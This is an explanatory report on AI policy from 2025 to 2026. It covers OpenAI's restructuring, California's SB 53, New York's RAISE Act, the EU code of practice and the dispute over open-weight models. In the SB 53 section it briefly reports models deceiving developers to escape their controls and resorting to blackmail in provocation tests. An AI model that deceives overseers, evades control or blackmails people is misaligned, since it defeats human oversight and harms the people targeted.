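They did so on 17 April in a 25-page letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), which they made public six days later. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, eleven professors of law, economics or business, and the AI researchers Hinton, Russell and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face. Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, organised the letter with Tyler Whitmer, of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and two of Encode's staff. Hinton said he was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk".

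The signatories began with OpenAI's articles of incorporation. Under the articles, the charity's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and building AGI is only one way to pursue it. They cited a Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby*, in which the court held that people who run a charity with a specific purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose, and that they have no power to do anything that clearly threatens it.

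They concluded from this that the nonprofit could not sell control even at a fair price. They argued that control of a leading AI developer was the most useful thing a charity with this purpose could own, and that no amount of money would buy the same influence elsewhere. Nor could OpenAI make up for the loss by funding schools and clinics, because a charity must use its assets for the purpose donors gave them for. The signatories compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

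The signatories' argument is weakest if OpenAI can't raise money, because a charity that controls a company nobody will fund soon has little influence over AGI. The signatories answered that OpenAI's mission did not require it to win the race, and that its charter told it to help a safer rival in some circumstances. They also pointed out that investors' complaints, as OpenAI described them, were largely about the unfamiliar profit cap, and that OpenAI had not explained why removing the cap meant removing the nonprofit's control as well. This was their best reply, and OpenAI's next plan showed that it could remove one without the other.

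The letter listed six safeguards that the restructuring would remove or put in doubt:

- the priority of the mission over profit
- a duty to the public that the attorneys general could enforce
- the cap on investors' profits
- a board with an independent majority
- the nonprofit's ownership of AGI
- the promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it

The signatories asked Bonta and Jennings to put thirteen questions to OpenAI, halt the restructuring and preserve all six safeguards. They also wanted changes to the nonprofit's board, including giving it its own staff and budget, ensuring that most directors had no financial interest in the company, and removing any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision.

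### Bengio and the letter he did sign

Bengio did not sign the April letter "Not for Private Gain", although SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General to block for-profit* (2025) reported that he had. The article seems to have confused the April letter with an earlier one. It also named two Google DeepMind researchers, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, who did not sign the April letter, and quoted a passage that does not appear in it.

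In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed. The employees asked companies not to silence or punish staff who warned about risks. They also wrote that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and said they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to change this.

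OpenAI's capped-profit company was the best-known structure of that kind. Hinton could doubt that it was enough and still object to dismantling it without contradicting himself. Bengio's 2024 endorsement fits his long-standing view that governments must check what companies do. His absence from the 2025 letter doesn't show that he approved of the restructuring.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May, less than two weeks after the letter became public, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Bret Taylor, the chairman, wrote that the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). The subsidiary would still become a PBC. Altman added that OpenAI would remove the profit cap, which he said had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but no longer did now that there were many.

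Taylor called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, but the finance chief of SoftBank, a Japanese investor, said that from SoftBank's point of view "nothing has really changed" from the earlier plan. SoftBank had agreed to invest $30 billion, with the right to claw back $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure. Investors who had wanted the nonprofit to give up control were apparently content with a plan that kept it in charge.

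Critics attributed this to the change in governance. The nonprofit's board had managed the company directly and owed its duty to the mission. Under the new structure, it would choose the PBC's directors, who would have to weigh shareholders' interests. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* noted that legal scholars could not find any case in which a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its public purpose. Whitmer said the plan would shift enforcement from public officials to "self interested shareholders".

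OpenAI's lawyers defended the restructuring in a 13-page letter to Bonta on 15 May, the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They were answering a separate petition of 9 April from California nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders. They said that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's governance. Obsolete said this contradicted a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round had attracted more money than OpenAI sought. Both can be true, since some investors may decline to join a popular round, but a company offered more money than it sought was not yet short of capital.

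The lawyers also mentioned Musk nearly twenty times. They wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors stood to "massively profit if OpenAI falters" and suggested that the petitioners' legal arguments echoed those of its competitors. This was a fair point about Musk. OpenAI had also pointed out in April that some of the twelve former employees who offered a brief in his lawsuit now worked at Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported. But the organisers of "Not for Private Gain" replied that none of their signatories worked for a competitor and that they had taken no money from one. Their argument relied mainly on OpenAI's own articles and on what Altman had told Congress, so it would be just as strong even if Musk had funded them.

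In August, more than 100 people and groups, including Hinton, signed a letter asking OpenAI seven questions about its legal duties, its directors' financial conflicts, the profit cap and the ownership of AGI. The signatories complained that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table", as quoted by Futurism, because the same people were negotiating for the charity and the company. Encode (2025) did not list Bengio among the notable signatories. The letter was more modest than the one in April because it asked OpenAI to disclose the terms of the deal instead of asking officials to stop it.

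### The terms of October 2025

California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring on 27 and 28 October, after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) opens with a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state, a reminder that Bonta had more than AGI to think about. The main conditions on governance were stricter:

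- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board.
- OpenAI must publish yearly reports on its mission, meet the attorney general's staff regularly, and give 21 days' notice before changing the PBC's mission or who controls it.

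The organisers of the April letter compared this outcome with OpenAI's first plan in Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). On the six safeguards, the results were:

| Safeguard | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | No | Only for safety and security |
| Attorneys general can enforce the duty to the public | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
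| Cap on investors' profits | Reportedly removed | Removed |
| Independent majority on the board | Not promised | Required, but the PBC's board judges who is independent |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist a safer project | Not promised | Kept as a principle, but not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation |

The restructuring therefore removed two safeguards and weakened four others. The critics called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan but said it was still contrary to the charity's mission.

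The organisers regretted that lobbying was not explicitly counted as a safety decision. OpenAI's managers can apparently still put shareholders first when they decide whether to fight a safety bill like SB 1047.

The nonprofit's power over appointments may also mean little, because all but one of its directors sat on the PBC's board. The agreements require a second director from outside the PBC's board within a year, but most of the directors would still be supervising themselves. Shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the company. The attempt to dismiss Altman is arguably a counterexample, but its failure supports Weissman's broader point.

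The nonprofit received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. In January 2025 the press had reported a figure of about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of OpenAI depending on the valuation used. Most accounts of the gain compare these two dollar amounts, so they include the rise in OpenAI's own value. At the October valuation of $500 billion, the earlier share would have been worth roughly $44 billion to $95 billion. The larger share therefore added about $35 billion to $86 billion, and OpenAI's higher valuation accounts for the rest of the gain.

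Outsiders cannot tell whether the charity is richer than it would have been under the old structure. It gave up all profit above the cap, which could have been an enormous sum if AGI is as lucrative as OpenAI expects. In return it got a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. The organisers worried that it gives the charity, which is meant to be cautious, a reason to prefer speed.

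### The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit company, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion into the nonprofit (Ruwitch, 2026). On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyers promised to appeal.

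OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jury had confirmed the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to the Miami Herald. The jurors had decided only when Musk should have sued, so their verdict neither confirmed Savitt's description nor settled whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Hinton had spoken on that second question, and the October agreements remained the only binding answer to it.

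### Whose pressure counted

The attorneys general probably did the most to change OpenAI's plan. They could take the company to court, Jennings had hired financial advisers to examine the deal, and both she and OpenAI credited talks with the two offices for the decision to keep the nonprofit in control. Jennings had an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to credit the talks if they hadn't mattered.

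It is harder to tell how far the letters influenced the officials. The April letter reached them only 18 days before OpenAI reversed course, by which time Jennings had been reviewing the plan for six months. Some of the final terms match what the signatories had asked for. The clearest example is the charter, which promises to help a safer rival. The campaigners had been raising it since December 2024, and a lawyer in Jennings's office later called it "one of the key concessions". But a competent lawyer could have found the charter in OpenAI's documents without the campaigners' help.

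Such matches can be misleading, as the power to remove PBC directors shows. The Financial Times reported in February that OpenAI was considering this power as a defence against a takeover by Musk, who had just offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The organisers recommended it on 12 May, three days before OpenAI's lawyers confirmed it.

So Musk contributed more through his bid than through his failed lawsuit. His $97.4 billion offer made it awkward to value the charity's interest at $30 billion. His complaint also made public a 2015 email from Altman that the April signatories quoted. But his involvement gave OpenAI an easy way to dismiss everyone else.

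The "civic leaders" whom Taylor thanked were more likely the California charities than the scientists. The charities' coalition, which grew from more than 50 groups to more than 60, had standing in Bonta's state, and OpenAI's lawyers answered it in detail. The former employees could testify to how OpenAI had used its charter to recruit and reassure them. Gonzalez Rogers declined to consider the brief that twelve of them offered, but ten signed the April letter, and Hedley helped lead the campaign throughout.

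Hinton's signature on the April letter probably helped a technical complaint about corporate structure reach the newspapers, but there is little sign that it did more. Booth's *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In* names him first among the signatories, ahead of Lawrence Lessig. But the dispute was mainly about charity law, which Lessig and the other law professors knew far better than he did. Without him, the letter would have made the same argument and still had two Nobel laureates among its signatories, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions Hinton.

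## 2025: transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union

The dispute over OpenAI ended with conditions on that company alone. In 2025 legislators returned to rules for every frontier developer, but most sought less than Scott Wiener had in SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

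### The working group's report

The working group that Newsom had asked Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to lead published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, and that government collect reports of harm after models are released, as it does for aviation.

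The group accepted simulations, history and scientific reasoning as the empirical evidence Newsom had called for, so meeting his standard did not require waiting until AI had hurt somebody. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. It also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, including evidence from companies with a commercial reason to play it down. OpenAI had written in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

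On open weights, the group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the test that one of its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, had helped develop. Developers cannot see what happens to downloaded copies of their models, so the group also suggested that the companies hosting the files could help track them by reporting how many people download them.

Bengio influenced the report, though he did not write it. It took its account of AI's capabilities and risks from the first International AI Safety Report, which he had chaired, and he was one of 24 people who reviewed the March draft. The reviewers also included Arvind Narayanan and Ion Stoica, who had doubted the case for SB 1047 or opposed the bill, so being listed as a reviewer did not imply endorsement.

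### What SB 53 requires

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and added disclosure requirements based on the report three weeks after it appeared. The state Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary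 of its risk assessments and any role outsiders played in them.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The property damage threshold is twice that of SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
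| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Follow the company's own published framework |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but the company must explain how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
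| Open weights | No release if an unreasonable risk remains, and some responsibility for modified copies | Release allowed if the developer publishes the required report |

For the $150 million model in the earlier example, the maximum penalty for a first violation falls from $15 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a "large" company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model and disclose incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't. The working group had warned against selecting companies by general measures of size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and risky model. Legislators wrote in the law's preamble that smaller companies' models might require another law later.

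The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a narrower group than under SB 1047, which also covered contractors. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

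Under California's SB 53, publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because the law defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" or "copying". The developer therefore has to publish its transparency report no later than the weights, but doesn't have to prove that the model is safe. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model apparently becomes a frontier developer only if they use more than 10²⁶ operations of their own, so SB 53 avoids the arguments about derivatives that took up much of the summer of 2024.

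A company can still restrict its own releases. In February 2025, Meta published a framework in which it promised not to release models it judged to pose a high or critical risk. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty if a large developer breaks such a promise, but the developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

SB 53 also addresses a weakness in the marginal-risk test. A developer may disregard a risk from information that is already public, but only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model." The developer therefore can't disregard a risk just because a slightly weaker model, already released by someone else, provides the same information.

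### Statements and signatures in California

Hinton and Bengio supported SB 53 in statements that Encode AI (2025) published on 9 July. Hinton called greater transparency "an important step" towards addressing the risks of AI. Bengio also described the bill as a step, so neither man presented it as enough. Seventeen months earlier, Hinton had asked for "legislation with real teeth", a standard that SB 53 hardly meets with its maximum penalty of $1 million.

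Part of SB 53 concerns the kind of deceptive behaviour that Bengio cited in his statement. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Wiener's office called the requirement a world first. It doesn't cover behaviour in tests designed to provoke such behaviour, such as those in which models had resorted to blackmail.

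Wiener's office relied less on Hinton's and Bengio's names than it had in 2024. The California State Senate's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, which his office issued while SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, quoted eight supporters but neither man. It introduced Li, a scientist Newsom had chosen himself, as the "godmother of AI" and presented the bill as the work of her group.

In April, Hinton and Bengio had backed a different approach, California's SB 813. In a letter published by Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, they joined Stuart Russell, Lawrence Lessig and others in supporting the bill. It would have the attorney general accredit private expert bodies to write safety standards and assess developers against them. Developers that chose to take part would receive some legal protection.

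SB 813 would have provided the outside verification that SB 53 lacks. But companies might have preferred the most lenient assessor, a risk familiar from credit-rating agencies. The signatories trusted accreditation to prevent this. They called the bill the "most responsive, well-designed model yet", although its scheme was voluntary and they had told Newsom that voluntary promises were not enough. The legislature did not pass SB 813 in 2025.

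### How New York's law changed

New York's legislature at first stayed closer to SB 1047 than California did. On 12 June 2025 it passed the RAISE Act, by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, which shared several features with SB 1047. The act applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models (Gounardes, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). It also prohibited them from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements*, 2025). TechCrunch reported when the bill passed that Hinton and Bengio had both championed it.

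Its sponsors publicized this support. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), issued in July, they said that "the literal godfathers of AI" were warning about bioweapons and cyberattacks. They used the phrase again in August and named nobody either time. Journalists also call LeCun a godfather of AI, so a reader could have assumed that he agreed.

LeCun took no prominent part in the debate over either state's bill. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. But the AI Alliance, which Meta had co-founded, campaigned against the RAISE Act. In a June letter, the AI Alliance (2025) said the bill would likely be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in New York. It argued that developers could not foresee every use of a published model or prevent its misuse.

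That was too broad, because the bill addressed critical harm, not every possible misuse. As with SB 1047, the prohibition would probably have affected few models. The AI Alliance had a better point about distillation. According to its campaign page, the bill also covered developers who spent more than $5 million distilling a frontier model. A well-funded start-up could spend that much.

Governor Kathy Hochul removed most of what the alliance disliked. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that she sent the legislature a counterproposal almost identical to SB 53, and after a stalemate the sponsors negotiated some of their provisions back in. She signed the act on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it in 2026.

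The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which also applies when a company reasonably believes that one has occurred. They gained a new oversight office and a requirement that companies describe their precautions "in detail". They lost the ban on unsafe releases and the threshold based on computing costs, which could have covered Chinese developers and well-funded companies with little revenue. The original fines were $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeat violations, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). Under the deal, the maximum for repeat violations is $3 million (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025)).

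The rewritten law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and in November 2026 the state opened a portal where large developers must register. The law's thresholds are now the same as California's, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, as they are from California's, so although the public will see what companies promise, it often won't learn about incidents.

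### Bengio's part in the European code

Bengio had more direct influence in Europe, where he helped write the rules. The EU AI Act imposed duties on developers of the most capable models but left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting about a thousand participants. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures against systemic risk. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, the day after Wiener announced his amendments to SB 53.

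Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to set in advance the level of risk they will accept, and to release a model only if they judge its risks to be below that level. California had dropped a similar condition after the veto. The code makes some allowance for openness, since developers no longer have to protect weights against theft once they publish them. But they must first conclude that publishing is acceptably safe.

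Meta refused to sign the code. On 18 July its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta remained subject to the Act and would have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

Mistral, which also publishes open-weight models and had lobbied against the Act's duties in 2023, signed the code. This is some evidence that a company that publishes open weights could accept the code, although signing was less of a burden for a company with few models above the Act's threshold. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which Bengio had worked on.

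In *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (New York State Senate, 2025), Gounardes and Bores argued that if Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI could sign Europe's code, the claim that developers couldn't comply with the RAISE Act had always been "a lie". They didn't mention Meta's refusal, but their argument was a good answer to companies that had called such duties impossible, because the code's condition on release resembled the one in their bill.

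### The attempt to stop state laws

While these bills were moving, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban from a budget bill. Encode campaigned against the ban mainly by showing how many groups and people opposed it, in five open letters representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents.

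In New York, Gounardes and Bores condemned the proposed ban in a statement published by the State Senate. The statement linked to the University of Oxford's announcement of a 2024 paper that Hinton and Bengio had written with other experts. This was a minor connection to the fight, which state officials and parents' groups had their own reasons to join.

President Trump revived the idea in an executive order on 11 December, threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. IAPP called it the first major state AI bill to pass despite the order.

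### Why these laws passed

Hinton and Bengio's endorsements can't by themselves explain why SB 53 became law, because they had endorsed SB 1047 too. The state Senate had also approved the final version of SB 1047 by a similar margin. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill but signed SB 53, so the explanation must be something that mattered to him.

The most obvious difference is that SB 53 required much less than SB 1047. New York is a rough test of whether that mattered. Its legislature passed a bill close to SB 1047, also backed by Hinton and Bengio, and Hochul agreed to sign it only after removing the limit on releases and most of the fines. Two governors are a small sample, but both accepted disclosure requirements and rejected a legal bar on dangerous releases.

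Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 made it easier for Newsom to sign, but it probably resulted largely from the bill's duties being lighter than SB 1047's. In 2024 Anthropic had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. By the time it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, the bill included the 15-day reporting deadline that Wiener had refused Anthropic a year earlier. Legislators also noted in the text that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

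The working group mattered more in California than in New York. SB 53's preamble cites "the Governor's California Report on Frontier AI Policy", and Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had commissioned. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53, gave the group's recommendations and the bill's limited scope as reasons to expect him to sign. Hochul had no such group, but she adopted much of its advice by copying California's law. Federal inaction also helped SB 53, since Newsom had written in his SB 1047 veto message that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

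Of these explanations, the weaker duties best account for the outcome in both states, and the working group helps explain why Newsom could present his signature as consistent with his veto. There is little evidence that the two men's public statements decided the outcome in either state. Bengio's scientific work influenced California's law more clearly. The first International AI Safety Report had warned of "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks" and of losing control of AI. The working group repeated that list, and California's legislators put the same three dangers, in the same order, into the preamble of SB 53.

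Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, by Representative Daniel Didech, which was the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The requirement revived one of SB 1047's stricter duties within two years of that bill's veto. By October even the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called mandated transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

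## 2025 and 2026: LeCun and the renewed fight over open weights

LeCun took little part in the state debates of 2025, but that November he returned to the subject of open models. Anthropic had just published its report on the suspected Chinese state hackers who had used Claude. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote on X that AI would "destroy us" unless regulating it became a national priority. LeCun replied that Murphy was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that shield established companies from competition. He wrote that they were using "dubious studies" to scare everyone so that governments would regulate open-source models "out of existence". He had used the same phrase before the Senate in 2023.

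Claude is a closed model, so the attack was not an argument against open weights in particular. LeCun objected to the laws he expected such reports to encourage. Eight months later, officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on open models, though their main worry was China.

### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist when he replied to Murphy, and a few days later he confirmed that he was leaving. Kitson reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) that he thought Meta cared too much about short-term gains and catching up with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. His new company, AMI Labs, which Kitson describes as open source, raised €1 billion in one day in 2026.

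The move replaced one conflict of interest with another. LeCun no longer works for a company that had built its AI strategy on publishing Llama, but he now chairs AMI, a start-up that competes for money and researchers with the companies he accuses of exaggerating. He said at the RAISE conference in July that he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026), and AMI's investors have in effect bet that he is right. He therefore gains if people believe that today's models are less capable and less dangerous than Anthropic and OpenAI say.

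This second conflict is probably weaker than the first. A rule on frontier language models could have forced Meta to change its plans, whereas AMI is building a different kind of system. LeCun's consistency since leaving Meta also counts in his favour. But he no longer sees a large developer's unreleased models, so he is less able to judge how fast language models are improving, and he has a stake in one answer to that question.

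### Why restrictions returned

In 2024 the open-weight models that worried legislators came mainly from Meta. By 2026 the best open-weight models came from China, whose developers had cut the Americans' lead from as much as five years to a few months, according to DW. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July at a much lower price than comparable models (Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*).

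Security incidents added to the alarm. That month Fortune (2026) broke the news that OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, and reported that officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly to prevent a crippling cyberattack. But the Hugging Face breach and the attacks that Anthropic reported in November 2025 involved systems belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed. The incidents bear on open weights only indirectly, because they showed what frontier models can do and open models tend to reach the same level some months later.

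### The order of 12 June

The government's most drastic step of the year also concerned closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable, its most advanced models. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

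The legal basis for the controls was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that nobody had settled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends its model a prompt and gets a reply. No court had to decide, because Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June.

Critics accused Anthropic of bringing the order on itself. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cited a Financial Times count in which about five of every 1,000 words Anthropic published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. The count doesn't establish why Lutnick acted. But the episode fits poorly with LeCun's theory that Anthropic issued its warnings to get rid of open rivals. If the critics are right, the warnings first helped to remove Anthropic's own best product for almost three weeks.

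LeCun condemned the order anyway. At the VivaTech fair in Paris, where he compared it to suppressing the printing press, he also called it a tool of power and predicted that it would achieve little, according to Kitson. He added that the fundamental flaw of American models was that they were closed, while many Chinese ones were at least open-weight.

The order was the strongest evidence yet for his argument about dependence. A foreign hospital that relied on Fable would have lost it overnight because of a letter it had never seen, while one running downloaded weights would have been unaffected. Hinton's side can draw the opposite lesson, because officials who thought a model was dangerous got it withdrawn worldwide within about a day, which nobody could do with Kimi K3.

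### LeCun at the United Nations

LeCun developed the point about dependence in his keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, also in June. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, reported that he repeated the warning about proprietary AI assistants that he had given the Senate in 2023. LeCun said it would be "very dangerous" for cultural diversity, democracy and human rights if these assistants came from a few companies on the American West Coast and in China.

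Most countries can't afford to build a leading model, so LeCun proposed that they train one together. In Project Tapestry, which he helped to launch, each partner would train a copy of a shared model on its own books, archives and recordings. Each partner would keep that material and share only the adjusted weights, or "parameter vectors", which the project would combine into one global model. LeCun thought this model could surpass the proprietary systems. Delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed that open-source AI was their only way to be more than consumers of the technology.

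Tapestry is a project of the AI Alliance, which had campaigned against SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. The project gives the alliance a more constructive case than opposing regulation. But its design solves the problem of sharing data, and the cost of chips is at least as large a barrier to frontier AI for most countries.

Some Americans feared that the June order was only a beginning. On 19 June, Lambert and Xu (2026) wrote in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that future rules might ban open source deliberately or by accident. They accepted that open models near the frontier were worth monitoring. They argued mainly that American start-ups were building on Chinese models because they could not afford Anthropic's or OpenAI's prices, and that the remedy was to fund better open models in the United States.

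### The proposals of July 2026

Kimi K3 revived ideas that the Trump administration had already rejected. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered several in 2025, including putting Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence, and issuing an executive order to make American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who wanted to protect innovation blocked every proposal, but some of those colleagues, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left.

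David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, publicly made much the same accusation as LeCun. He wrote on 19 July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models.

Within days the administration narrowed its complaint. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to make Kimi K3. He defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, threatened sanctions for such copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) also reported that a joint test by the British and American AI institutes found Kimi K3 significantly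 weaker than other frontier models at cyber tasks. This result weakened the most urgent argument for acting against Kimi K3, though not against its successors.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had privately debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

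### The open letter

On Friday 24 July technology companies published a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Reporters usually credited it to Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who promoted it in his first post on X. Microsoft also published the text and kept the list of signatories.

Accounts of who signed differ because the list grew quickly. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026)). PPC Land counted 77 signatories and dated them all to 24 July, but the original list shows that they did not all sign that day. By 3 August there were more than 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

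The signatories argued that open weights let organisations use AI cheaply, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They conceded that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they thought defenders needed models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models created "single points of failure". They asked policymakers to fund computing for researchers and avoid "premature restrictions". They favoured targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying of closed models.

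Many of the signatories had money at stake. Shepard (2026) pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips when open models are more widely used. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, since it sells access to closed models. It may have wanted to avoid being isolated like Anthropic, and it risked little by signing because the letter contained no promise to publish anything.

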